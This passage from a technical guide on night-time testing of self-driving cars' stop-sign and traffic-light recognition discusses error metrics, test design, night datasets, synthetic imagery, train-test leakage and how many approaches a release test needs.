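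| Wrong signal colour | Approaches with each combination of true and reported colour |
| Wrong lane | Approaches on which the car uses another lane's sign or signal, or ignores its own |
| False stops | Reports that would make the car stop needlessly, per hour of driving |

The recognition distance for the worst twentieth of signs matters more than the median, because the car's speed has to suit nearly all signs. The tester should record a sign that the car never recognises as 0 metres, because leaving out these signs would make the result look better than it is.

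The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the share of frames lost. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* tested this with a simulated car following another vehicle towards a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle ahead, but only up to about 75 per cent. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect, and even a car that detected the vehicle in few frames could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

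A test should count each type of signal-colour error separately because the consequences differ. A car that reports red as green may drive into crossing traffic, while one that reports green as red stops needlessly. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which describes a set of labelled driving scenes, reports error rates for a simple method that classifies lamps by the hue and brightness of their pixels. In 11,318 hand-labelled examples, the method confused red and green in 0.40 to 1.34 per cent of cases, depending on the test set. Yellow caused the most errors, so the developers used the method to label only red and green lamps. The method also requires a minimum strength of colour, so it would have trouble with a lamp overexposed to white.

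A car can recognise every colour and still obey the wrong light. When there is no map, some software assumes that the largest and topmost light is the relevant one, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that this often fails at complex junctions. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, tested the whole task by asking models whether the signals allowed the car to go straight on, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. They report a false-go rate, the share of forbidden movements that the model allowed, and a false-stop rate, the share of permitted movements that it forbade:

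| Model | Correct answers | False go | False stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' own | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| TLD-READY | 91.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| TopoPoint | 86.8% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, without training for the task | 62.5% | 1.3% | 48.8% |

TopoPoint gets 87 per cent of the answers right but allows more than half of the forbidden movements. This is possible because the published rates imply that only about 24 per cent of the movements in the test are forbidden, so a model that always answered "go" would be right about 76 per cent of the time. Nemotron, a general-purpose model, has the lowest false-go rate, but only because it also forbids nearly half of the permitted movements.

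These are scores per image, so a night test should convert them into scores per approach. It should also avoid the benchmark's convention for signals that the people who prepared the data couldn't reliably match to a movement. They recorded that no signal controlled the movement, which counts as "go". This makes sense for a right turn that has no signal of its own, but in a dark image a signal may be present and too hard to make out, and the "correct" answer would then be to drive on. The tester should take the true colour from the signal controller's record. If the detector reported the right colour for the car's own signal but the scene estimate contains another, the fault is probably in assigning signals to lanes.

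The test should report false stops as a rate per hour, because precision depends on how many signs the route has. A detector that finds every sign and causes two false stops an hour has a precision of 95 per cent on a route with 40 stop signs an hour, and zero on a motorway with none.

A fair comparison of two detectors also needs thresholds that give them the same rate of false stops, since either could recognise signs earlier by reporting fainter shapes. *CaTDet* (2018), an early study of detection delay, compared detectors at the same precision instead. Mao and colleagues found that this method can lower a detector's measured delay even when the detector is no better at finding objects early. If it becomes more confident about objects it has already been detecting for a while, its precision improves. The tester can then lower the threshold until precision is back where it was, which shortens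 the measured delay.

### Metrics that use the car's plan

Some researchers weight each perception error by its effect on the driving. The best-known example is the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced. They trained a neural planner to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. The metric runs this planner once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $o$, and adds up the differences between the two predictions:

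$$PKL = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\;\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds ahead, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is zero if the detections are perfect, and close to zero if the errors don't affect the plan, as when the detector misses a parked car well off the route. Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of scenes that PKL and a standard benchmark score ranked differently, and asked which set of errors was more dangerous. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL ranked as worse.

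As published, PKL is unsuitable for a stop-sign test. Its planner takes in detected objects and a map of crossings, pavements and car parks. Neither includes signs or signals, so deleting every stop sign would leave the score unchanged. An engineer would have to train a new planner that takes signs as input and obeys them.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that a change of plan is also a poor measure of harm. A car that makes a wide detour around a cone that doesn't exist changes its plan a great deal and loses little. A car that moves slightly to one side and hits a real cone changes its plan much less, with a worse result. Their metric, TIP, measures how much an error reduces the advantage of the best action $a^*$ over any alternative $a$:

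$$I = \min_a\big[(U_q(a^*) - U_q(a)) - (U_p(a^*) - U_p(a))\big]$$

$U_p$ is an action's expected value given the true scene, and $U_q$ is its expected value given what the car perceives. With the earlier costs of 9 for missing a stop sign and 1 for a needless stop, stopping is 9 points better than driving on when a sign is present. If perception misses the sign, stopping looks 1 point worse, so the error scores −1 − 9 = −10. If perception gives the sign a probability of 0.3, stopping looks 2 points better (an expected cost of 0.7 against 2.7), so the error scores 2 − 9 = −7. The car stops in the second case, so a metric that checked only the chosen action would record no error, even though a slightly fainter sign could have changed the result.

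TIP also handles distance sensibly. Li and Yang simulated a car driving at 14 metres per second, which needed about 30 metres to stop, and deleted a stationary obstacle at different distances ahead. PKL rated misses as worst when the obstacle was nearest. TIP gave its worst score to a miss at 30 metres, because that was the last point at which detecting the obstacle could have prevented the crash. Ten drivers judged pairs of real perception errors that the two metrics ranked differently, and agreed with TIP 61 per cent of the time, a fairly modest lead.

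*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) instead weights each error by how sensitive the planner is to the road user involved. Li and Yang object that this estimates the effect of large changes from the effect of small ones, and missing a stop sign entirely is a large change.

All of these scores, like the earlier test of whether a scene estimate is adequate, need a planner that obeys stop signs. They are also open-loop, so they may not predict what happens on the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems on an open-loop benchmark and a closed-loop one. The overall rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but the collision part of the open-loop benchmark had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving performance. Eight systems are too few to estimate that second figure precisely.

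For stop signs, an engineer can get most of the benefit of PKL and TIP with much less work by using the earlier formula to convert each recognition distance into the braking the car needs. The result shows whether the car could still have stopped comfortably, or at all. PKL and TIP are more useful when the planner has to account for many kinds of object at once. In Li and Yang's tests, for example, a standard detection score kept rising through most of a detector's training, while PKL and TIP barely improved after about the halfway point.

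### Which conditions to combine

A stop sign can be hard to recognise because of the road, the weather, the sign or the car. Suppose an engineer varies six factors: speed (four settings), street lighting (two), the sign's condition (four), weather (three), the state of the car's headlamps (two) and an oncoming car's headlamps (three). That makes 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 576 combinations. If each took ten minutes to set up and drive, approaching the sign once in every combination would take 96 hours of darkness.

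Many faults appear when just one or two conditions coincide, such as a worn sign and oncoming glare. An engineer can look for these with a much smaller set of runs that includes every pair of settings at least once. There are 16 pairs of speed and sign condition, and each run covers only one of them, so the set needs at least 16 runs. In this case 16 are enough:

| Run | Speed (mph) | Sign | Weather | Oncoming car | Street lights | Headlamps |
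|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | New | Dry | None | Off | Clean |
| 2 | 25 | Worn | Dew | Near | On | Dirty |
| 3 | 25 | Tilted | Rain | Any | Off | Dirty |
| 4 | 25 | Part covered | Any | Far | On | Clean |
| 5 | 35 | New | Dew | Far | Off | Dirty |
| 6 | 35 | Worn | Dry | Any | On | Clean |
| 7 | 35 | Tilted | Any | Near | Off | Clean |
| 8 | 35 | Part covered | Rain | None | On | Dirty |
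| 9 | 45 | New | Rain | Near | On | Clean |
| 10 | 45 | Worn | Any | None | Off | Dirty |
| 11 | 45 | Tilted | Dry | Far | On | Dirty |
| 12 | 45 | Part covered | Dew | Any | Off | Clean |
| 13 | 55 | New | Any | Any | On | Dirty |
| 14 | 55 | Worn | Rain | Far | Off | Clean |
| 15 | 55 | Tilted | Dew | None | On | Clean |
| 16 | 55 | Part covered | Dry | Near | Off | Dirty |

The engineer can fill the cells marked "any" with any value, and should use them to test the combinations that seem most dangerous. For example, choosing dew in run 10 tests a worn, wet sign on an unlit road at 45 mph.

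The table assumes dipped headlamps because drivers have to dip them for oncoming traffic. Testing full beam takes a few extra runs on empty roads. Sign position also matters, so the engineer should spread the runs over several sites, with signs on the left, on the right and just after a bend.

A test set that covers every pair of settings can still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 48 rows (4 × 4 × 3) instead of 16. Each row describes one kind of approach, which the engineer has to drive many times to measure a failure rate.

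Traffic lights need a separate table, with the type of signal in place of the sign's condition. Zhao and colleagues include arrows, flashing lamps and unlit signals, as well as the three steady colours, among the states that software has to recognise. Flashing signals are a good test of the software's memory. A red lamp that flashes once a second may be dark for half a second at a time, which is five frames at ten frames a second. The three-frame vote that Schmidt and colleagues used would miss the lamp during the dark part of every cycle, and the car might treat the signal as unlit or as repeatedly changing. In the US, a flashing red light means the same as a stop sign. Some runs should also have a green light for the next lane beside a red one for the car's own.

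### Controls

The tester should also drive the same approaches by day, at the same speeds and in equally light traffic. If the car recognises a sign at 120 metres by day and 60 at night, darkness or something that comes with it has halved the distance. If the daytime distance is only 65 metres, the main problem is probably the camera's resolution or the detector.

Sites without signs are just as important, and should include junctions that look as if they should have a stop sign, to catch software that infers the sign from the road layout. The tester should also switch off the map's entries for signs and signals, or the car may report a sign that its camera never detected. A human driver should hold a steady speed until the car reaches the required distance, then brake for the stop line, while the perception software runs in the background.

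The route also needs things that resemble signs and signals in the dark, such as tail lamps, red shop lights, reflections on a wet road and lit advertisements. Mishra and Lone (2025) photographed Indian roads at night for *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, and advertisements were the largest class in their collection, with 4,204 of 14,044 labelled boards. They also labelled damaged signs and signs nobody could identify, and included 4,000 night images without any signs.

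Mishra and Lone discarded frames in which glare or blur was so severe that no sign was discernible. This is reasonable for a training set, since a detector learns little from such frames, but in a release test it would remove the approaches on which the car is most likely to fail. The tester should keep every approach to a real sign and mark those on which people can't find the sign in the image. Whenever the car doesn't report the sign, the tester should count a miss, even on the marked approaches, because the car still had to stop.

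### A sample specification

The limits below are examples. A developer should set its own before the first test run, based on how often the car will encounter each situation and how much harm each error could cause.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | One version of the software, cameras, headlamps and thresholds throughout; map entries for signs and signals off |
| Required distance | 31 m at 25 mph, 57 m at 35 mph, 91 m at 45 mph, 133 m at 55 mph |
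| Successful approach to a sign | Correct type, position and lane in the scene estimate by the required distance, with no later gap longer than 0.2 s |
| Successful approach to a signal | As for a sign, with the correct colour or arrow, and each change reported within 0.3 s |
| Ground truth | A site survey on the day of the test for signs; the controller's record for signals |
| Sign conditions | The 16 runs above, at several sites, plus full beam on empty roads |
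| Signal conditions | Steady red, yellow and green; arrows; flashing red and yellow; unlit; a different colour for the next lane |
| Controls | The same approaches by day; similar junctions without signs; tail lamps, lit advertisements and reflections |
| Limit for late or missed signs | 1 in 100 approaches at each speed |
| Limit for a red signal reported as permission to go | 1 in 1,000 approaches, whether the cause is the colour or the lane |
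| Limit for false stops | 1 in 10 hours of night driving |
| Number of approaches | Enough to show statistically that the car meets each limit |
| Results to report | All six measures, separately for day and night and for each setting; median and worst twentieth of recognition distance; every failed approach, with its raw images |
| Exclusions | None after the run, except for faults in the test equipment that the tester recorded before seeing the result |

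## Where night test images and drives come from

To apply this specification, a tester needs examples of a car approaching signs and signals at night. Cheap sources, such as public photographs and simulated streets, are useful for finding faults. To estimate how often the car will miss a sign, the tester needs recordings made by the real car as it passes real signs.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
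|---|---|---|
| Public night datasets | Whether a detector copes with real darkness at all | How it performs with this car's cameras and headlamps |
| Recordings from the company's own cars | How often the real system misses signs on roads it uses | Failures that the cars didn't record |
| Repeated day and night drives on a closed track | How much darkness shortens the recognition distance | How common each difficult condition is on public roads |
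| Artificially darkened images | Some faults that low light causes | The failure rate on a real night |
| Simulators | Which combinations of conditions deserve a real test | The failure rate, unless someone has checked the simulator against real drives |
| Generative video models | Odd scenes that the tester hadn't thought of | Recognition distances, because the video has no real sign to measure from |

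### Public night photographs

Many road-scene datasets are public (Huang and colleagues examine 78), but few contain many signs at night. Mishra and Lone compare their dataset, INTSD, with eleven other traffic-sign datasets, only one of which consists mainly of night images. INTSD has 11,016 images from six districts of India, with signboards in 41 classes. All but 1,012 show night scenes. Most of the images come from videos shot with a $60 action camera, and the rest come from phones.

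Mishra and Lone used INTSD to test how much the training images matter. They trained the same models on daytime images of Indian signs, on night images, and on both, then tested them on real night images. Detectors trained only on daytime images reached an mAP@50 (mAP with a required overlap of half) of about 5 to 6 per cent, while those trained with night images scored over 90 per cent. This was still true when the researchers cut the number of night images to match the daytime set, so the gain didn't come just from having more data.

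The day-trained models were much better at classifying signs than at detecting them. They correctly classified 72 to 84 per cent of pictures already cropped around a sign. Precision averaged equally over the classes was lower, at 54 to 71 per cent, which suggests that the models did worse on rare signs. If a car misses signs at night, these results support checking the detector's training images before the classifier.

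Darkness may not explain the whole collapse in detection, though. The daytime training images came from another dataset, with different cameras, roads and labelling, and Mishra and Lone report no score for the day-trained detectors on daytime images. Those detectors might have done badly on INTSD's roads by day as well. Running them on INTSD's 1,012 daytime images, which come from the same routes as the night ones, would be a good way to check.

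The scores after night training are probably too high for a different reason. The researchers discarded frames in which glare or blur hid every sign. Suppose 1,000 frames each contain a real sign, they discard 200 as unreadable, and the detector finds the sign in 90 per cent of the rest. It has found 720 of the 1,000 signs, a true rate of 72 per cent.

Even careful labels can be too inaccurate for a release test. Mishra and Lone checked their labels and added missing boxes, which they put at 3.12 per cent. A test that allows 1 missed sign in 100 can't rely on labels that omit 3 in 100, especially as people are most likely to overlook the faintest signs. This is a good reason to survey the site instead of labelling the pictures.

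INTSD also can't provide a recognition distance, because the researchers kept only one video frame per second. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres in that time, so an approach from 91 metres would give four or five images. That is too few to show when the detector first reported the sign or whether it then stopped reporting it for half a second.

The other night dataset in the comparison is CNTSSS, which Lin, Wu and colleagues introduced in *YOLO-LLTS* (2025). It has 4,062 images from 17 Chinese cities, taken between dusk and late night in dry and rainy weather. Lin and colleagues trained detectors on images from 13 of the cities and tested them on images from the other four. Their own detector did best, finding 74.9 per cent of the signs, and 88.3 per cent of its detections were correct. They describe failures on roads with little or no street lighting and on signs that are extremely small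 or partly hidden. A distant stop sign on a country road could easily have all three problems. But the labels divide signs only into prohibitory, mandatory and warning, so the dataset can't show whether a detector recognises stop signs in particular.

Small differences in score on such datasets are a poor reason to choose one detector over another. Lin and colleagues report an mAP@50 of 81.2 per cent for their detector on CNTSSS, 1.6 points higher than YOLO-TS. When Mishra and Lone ran both detectors on the same dataset, the two scored 76.3 and 76.5.

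### Night images of traffic lights

INTSD and CNTSSS contain no labels for traffic lights, but BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images from the US, does. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, trained one detector on 36,728 of its daytime images and another on 27,971 of its night images, then tested both on 3,929 other night images. For traffic lights, the day-trained detector had an average precision of 8.3 per cent and the night-trained one 11.9 per cent. For signs, the figures were 18.6 and 23.8 per cent.

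All four scores are low, partly because the researchers shrank the images to 512 by 512 pixels and required boxes to fit very closely. The comparison between them is more useful. The day-trained detector scored about 70 per cent as high as the night-trained one on lights and nearly 80 per cent as high on signs, a much smaller drop than on INTSD. Because the day and night images came from the same dataset, this comparison may be a better guide to the effect of darkness alone. The smaller drop also strengthens the suspicion that other differences between the datasets contributed to Mishra and Lone's result.

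These scores measure only whether the detector found a light. A detector that found every light but reported every red one as green would score 100 per cent. BDD100K also puts all traffic signs in one class, so its labels don't distinguish stop signs from other signs. A tester could use it to reject a detector that can't find lights in the dark, but not to check whether the car gets the colour right.

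### Recordings from the company's own cars

A developer's own cars record with the same cameras, windscreen and headlamps as the cars it will deploy. They also pass signs in whatever condition the road agency has left them. If 100 cars each make ten approaches to stop signs a night, they record 1,000 approaches, although many will be to the same few signs.

The main risk lies in the rule for choosing which clips to save. If a car saves clips only when it detects a sign, it leaves no record of the signs it misses, and its recordings will show a miss rate of zero. Saving clips when the safety driver brakes hard records some misses, but not those where the driver slowed gently. It is safer for the developer to list junctions and have every car save every approach to them, whatever its software detected.

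Daytime drives are an easy way to make that list, because the same cars usually detect the signs well by day. But if a branch hides a sign or the daytime detector misses it, the sign will be missing from the list. The developer should therefore send people to check a random sample of junctions, including some where the list shows no sign.

### Driving the same path by day and by night

On a closed track, a tester can change the light and keep nearly everything else the same. Wang and colleagues did this for DarkDriving, a set of 9,538 matched pairs of day and night images. They made it in four steps:

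1. A person drove each route while the car recorded its position and speed.
2. The car then drove itself along the route, once by day and once at night. It found its position by comparing lidar measurements with a detailed map of the track, because satellite positioning can be unreliable.
3. For each daytime image, software looked for the night image taken from the nearest position and rejected the pair if the two positions were more than 5 centimetres apart. This left 13,811 pairs.
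4. Four people spent five hours each removing pairs in which something had moved or the match was visibly off.

The researchers also parked other cars in fixed places and varied their lights and the street lamps to create 12 lighting conditions.

DarkDriving contains no results on signs. Its labels cover only cars, and the test car drove at about 9 mph. But the method would suit a sign test well. The tester could put up a new stop sign and then a worn one, and have the car repeat the same approach to each at full speed by day and at night. If the car recognises the worn sign at 110 metres by day and 50 metres at night, darkness and the conditions that come with it, such as dew, have shortened the recognition distance by 60 metres.

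A sign test can also tolerate much looser matching. Wang and colleagues needed a 5-centimetre limit because they wanted to compare images pixel by pixel. At 91 metres from a sign, an error of 3 metres changes the sign's width in the image by only about 3 per cent. In the older Dark Zurich dataset, day and night images from public roads are matched to within metres using satellite positions, which would be accurate enough for most sign tests.

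### Brightening the image first

Wang and colleagues built their pairs to study image enhancement, in which software makes a dark picture look more like a daytime one before it reaches the detector. They tried six enhancement programs with two versions of a car detector, one trained on general photographs and the other trained further on daytime images of the track. The table gives average precision on the night images, in per cent, again with a required overlap of half.

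| Image given to the detector | General detector | Detector trained further on the track by day |
|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| CLIP-LIT | 30.9 | 18.3 |
| EnlightenGAN | 29.1 | 9.3 |
| LightTheNight | 22.7 | 14.1 |
| Retinexformer | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| LLFormer | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| SNR-Aware | 36.3 | 55.0 |

Five of the six programs made the general detector worse. Two of them, Retinexformer and LLFormer, nearly halved its score, even though they brought the night images much closer to the real daytime ones by a standard pixel-by-pixel measure. A better-looking image is therefore no evidence that a detector will find more in it. The two programs may have smoothed away details that the detector needed.

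In the first row, extra daytime training on the same roads also cut the night score by almost half. A team that adds more daytime pictures to fix missed signs could therefore make the problem worse.

SNR-Aware helped, but its score of 55 is probably too high. Wang and colleagues split each drive at random into training and test images, so nearly identical frames of the same parked car could end up in both sets. A program that had learned what the car looked like by day in a training frame could fill it in when it met a similar test frame. This can't explain the whole gain, because Retinexformer and LLFormer trained on the same images and gained much less. On nuScenes, which was recorded on other roads, SNR-Aware raised the score of a camera-only detector from 13.4 to 14.8 per cent, and that of a detector that also used radar from 43.5 to 48.1 per cent.

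None of this shows whether enhancement helps with distant signs. A stop sign 91 metres away would be about 27 pixels wide in DarkDriving's original images, but only about 6 pixels wide after the researchers shrank the images to 512 by 512 pixels, which they did before enhancing them. A developer who wants to use enhancement should treat it as part of the perception system and run the whole night test with it switched on. That includes counting false stops, because a program that fills in missing detail can also add a sign that isn't there.

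### Artificial night

Real night drives are slow to collect, so developers often make night images from labeled daytime ones. The simplest method is to change the brightness. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested how well such changes predict performance in real conditions. They took segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car and so on, and compared each model's score on artificially altered street images with its score on real images of night, fog, rain and snow.

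Averaged over 15 kinds of alteration, scores on artificially altered images predicted scores on real ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. For snow, the correlation was 0.87. Between an artificial change in brightness and real night, it was only 0.27, so the artificial scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the real ones. This isn't surprising, because night doesn't darken a scene evenly. The result might differ for sign detectors, but a developer would need to show that before relying on darkened images.

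A more ambitious method is to train a network to turn daytime images into night ones. These networks handle traffic lights especially poorly. They are usually trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real night scenes. Real night scenes contain many small bright lights, so the first network learns to add some, including red and green signals and tail lamps that weren't in the original scene. Li and colleagues trained ten detectors, each on daytime images plus night images from a different earlier method of this kind. On real night images, all ten were worse at finding traffic lights than a detector trained on daytime images alone, scoring between 3.5 and 6.5 per cent against 8.3. For signs, four of the ten did slightly better than the daytime-only detector and six did worse.

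Li and colleagues' own method penalises invented lights and signs. It raised the score for signs to 22.0, close to the 23.8 from real night training, but the score for traffic lights reached only 8.6. These experiments used converted images for training. If converted images were used for testing, the labels wouldn't include an invented red light, so a detector that correctly reported the light would be marked as making a false stop.

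Lin and colleagues say that converted images can't accurately assess performance at night, although they use two converted datasets themselves. Their results give this some support. The table shows mAP@50, in per cent, for four of the detectors they compared:

| Detector | TT100K-night (converted) | GTSDB-night (converted) | CNTSSS (real) | CCTSDB2021 (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 71.4 | 74.8 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
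| YOLOv8-L | 65.2 | 61.6 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| GOLD-YOLO-L | 60.5 | 53.3 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| YOLOv6-L | 57.4 | 56.2 | 79.8 | 82.0 |

On the converted images, YOLOv8-L leads GOLD-YOLO-L by 5 to 8 points, so a developer using them to choose between the two would pick YOLOv8-L. On real night images, YOLOv8-L is 5 points behind in one dataset and level in the other. The conversion may not be the reason, because the datasets also differ in country, sign types and training images. The same detector scores best on all four datasets, so converted images still have some use for comparisons.

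Only about 700 of the 16,356 training images in CCTSDB2021 show night scenes, yet the detectors in that column scored 80 per cent or more on 500 real night images. A small share of night images in the training set may be enough to avoid most of the collapse that Mishra and Lone found.

Simulators avoid wrong labels because the software places every sign itself. They can also run thousands of combinations of speed, weather and glare overnight. Wang and colleagues argue that simulation can't accurately capture the complexity of real night driving, though they don't test this. A simulator has to model retroreflection, or stop signs will be far too dim. It also needs the car's real headlamp pattern, exposure times and sensor noise.

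*NPSim* (2025) proposes a method between conversion and simulation. The method estimates the shapes and materials in a daytime photograph, then calculates how light would travel through the scene at night. The paper proposes judging the images by whether training on them improves results on real night photographs. That wouldn't show whether they are good test images, since images can be useful for training a network without predicting where it will fail.

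Generative video models can produce a whole night drive from a short description, but they are the hardest source to use as a test. If six reddish pixels appear beside the road, a tester can't check whether they were a stop sign. The sign's size and distance also may not be consistent from one frame to the next, so a recognition distance has no clear meaning.

To check whether a kind of artificial night is good enough, a tester can recreate real approaches and compare the results one by one. Suppose the car misses 10 signs in 200 real approaches and 10 in the simulated versions. The miss rates match, but if only two of the misses are on the same approaches, the simulator has predicted only two of the ten real failures. The real and simulated results would still agree on 184 of the 200 approaches, because most approaches are easy.

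Synthetic images are more clearly useful for training than for testing. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes pedestrian detectors trained on synthetic night images plus a few real ones. With real images equal to 20 per cent of the synthetic set, one detector had an average miss rate of 14.0 per cent, the same as after training on all the real night data. With only 5 per cent, another had a miss rate of 17.0 per cent, compared with 16.0 per cent after training on all the real data. If the same is true for signs, a developer could keep most of its real night recordings for testing.

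### When the car has seen the test route before

Holding recordings back for testing works only if the network hasn't already learned the places they show. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes leakage as information that reaches a system during training but isn't normally available when the system is in use. Leakage usually makes test results look better than they should. In driving data, it most commonly happens when the training and test cars drove down the same street.

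Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured this on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving. They found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes are within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that the training and test sets shared almost no places, trained new copies of four planners, and compared the old and new copies on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. A score of zero means the planner failed the scene completely, for example by leaving the road.

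| Planner | Score, places overlap | Score, places separate | Scenes scoring zero, overlap | Scenes scoring zero, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The share of complete failures roughly doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR, even though the drop in average score looks modest. A release test is meant to catch failures, so leakage can do more harm there than the drop in average score suggests.

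The planners do seem to have memorized places. The original DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher than the new copy where a training drive had passed in the same direction, but 0.7 points higher elsewhere. Some of the original planners also predicted the layout of roads outside the camera's view almost as well as the layout of roads within it. *Driving on Memory* replaced the current camera images with memories of earlier drives, and its planner still scored close to the leading camera-based methods on NAVSIM.

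Neither study tested signs, but because signs don't move, a network that has memorised a junction could pass the night test there without detecting the sign. To prevent this, the developer has to keep both the night test images and any daytime drives past the same signs out of training.

By this standard, Lin and colleagues' separation by city is a good example. INTSD is weaker because the same sign can appear in several of its images, and Mishra and Lone balanced their training and test groups by type of sign but don't describe separating them by route. Some of the 90 per cent may therefore come from memorising signs in the training images.

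A sign test also needs a wide gap between training and test areas, because a camera may see a stop sign from well over 100 metres away. A training drive that ends 80 metres before a test junction can still include its sign, so a gap of 200 metres would be safer. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) divided the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 by area. In nuScenes, removing the remaining test images within 60 metres of a training image made almost no difference to the results, but that study was about mapping the road close to the car.

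Developers who inherit a dataset can check it for leakage with a method from *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024). They deliberately put some training images into the test set and see how much the scores rise. The original division was probably clean if the scores jump, and probably already leaking if they hardly change. In that study, adding leakage to an already leaking division never raised the scores by more than 5 per cent. The method indicated a leak in the division the study used for KITTI, another popular driving dataset.

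Tests on familiar routes fairly measure most of the work of a robotaxi that serves one city, because it passes the same stop signs every night. They don't show what the car will do at a newly installed sign or in a suburb where the company starts service. The developer should report results for familiar and unfamiliar signs separately, and use the unfamiliar ones to decide whether the car is ready for new roads.

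Information about the test routes can also leak into the detector through the engineers' repairs. If a team studies every miss on the same 500 approaches, repairs the detector and runs the test again, the score will rise even if some repairs help only on those 500. The team needs a second set of approaches that nobody looks at until the software is final.

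## How much testing is enough to release the car

With a set of unseen approaches ready, the developer has to decide how many of them the car must get through before release. That depends on the miss rate the developer will accept. If a car misses a share $p$ of the signs it approaches, and each approach is independent of the others, the chance that it misses none in $n$ approaches is $(1-p)^n$. To show that the miss rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough approaches without a miss to bring that chance under 5 per cent:

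$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 299 approaches for a limit of 1 per cent and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the limit is close enough for planning. A car exactly at the limit would pass by luck only one time in 20, which statisticians call 95 per cent confidence. The chance that a car that passes is good enough also depends on how good such cars usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

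The sample specification therefore requires 299 clean approaches to stop signs at each of four speeds, or 1,196 in all. At ten minutes each, these approaches take about 200 hours of testing in the dark. The specification also requires 2,995 approaches to red signals without one false "go", and 30 hours of night driving without a false stop.

A miss rate of 1 per cent is still far too high for a finished car. A car that meets ten stop signs an hour would run one every ten hours on average. The 1 per cent limit makes sense for the camera and detector with the map switched off, but the whole car has to do much better. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 approaches. Few developers can run that many before release, so much of the evidence has to come from monitoring afterwards.

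### Allowing for a few misses

A test that permits no misses often fails good cars. A longer test can allow a few and still give a car at the 1 per cent limit only a 5 per cent chance of passing. The table shows how often cars of different quality would pass each kind:

| True miss rate | No misses in 299 approaches | At most 5 misses in 1,049 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
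| 0.2% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99% |

A car ten times better than the limit fails the short test about a quarter of the time. If it has to pass that test at each of four speeds, it has a 70 per cent chance of failing at least once. The longer test takes three and a half times as many approaches, but it may save time for a developer who is fairly sure of the car.

Before the first run, the team has to decide how many misses the test will allow. The test needs 299 approaches if it allows no misses, 473 if it allows one and 628 if it allows two. If the team instead starts with 299, extends to 473 after one miss and extends again to 628 after another, it gets three chances to pass the car. A car at the 1 per cent limit would then pass about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5.

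### Repeated passes of the same sign

These calculations assume independent approaches, and ten passes of one stop sign aren't independent. If the sign is worn and half hidden by a hedge, a car that misses it once will probably miss it again. If the car passes $m$ times at each sign and the results at one sign have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ passes are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

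independent ones. With ten passes per sign and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 passes are worth about 545. If the car misses none of them, the tester has shown a miss rate below roughly 0.55 per cent, not 0.1.

For a car that misses 5 per cent of approaches overall, a correlation of 0.5 means that once it has missed a sign, it has a 52.5 per cent chance of missing it on the next pass. The table shows how many passes and signs the tester would need to get the equivalent of 2,995 independent approaches:

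| Passes per sign | Passes needed | Different signs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 2 | 4,493 | 2,247 |
| 10 | 16,473 | 1,648 |

Even with unlimited passes, the tester would need about 1,500 signs, so finding new signs is usually a better use of the night than driving past the old ones again.

The formula is an approximation, and a test without misses gives no way to estimate the correlation. The tester can take a value from earlier tests in which the car missed signs, or assume the worst and count each sign once. Approaches on the same night also share the same weather, even when they are to different signs, so the tester should spread three hundred approaches over several weeks instead of making them all on one dry night.

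### Comparing day with night

The daytime control runs let the developer work out whether darkness makes the car worse, and by how much. Suppose the car visits 200 sites, once by day and once at night:

| | Recognised by day | Missed by day |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised at night | 176 | 2 |
| Missed at night | 18 | 4 |

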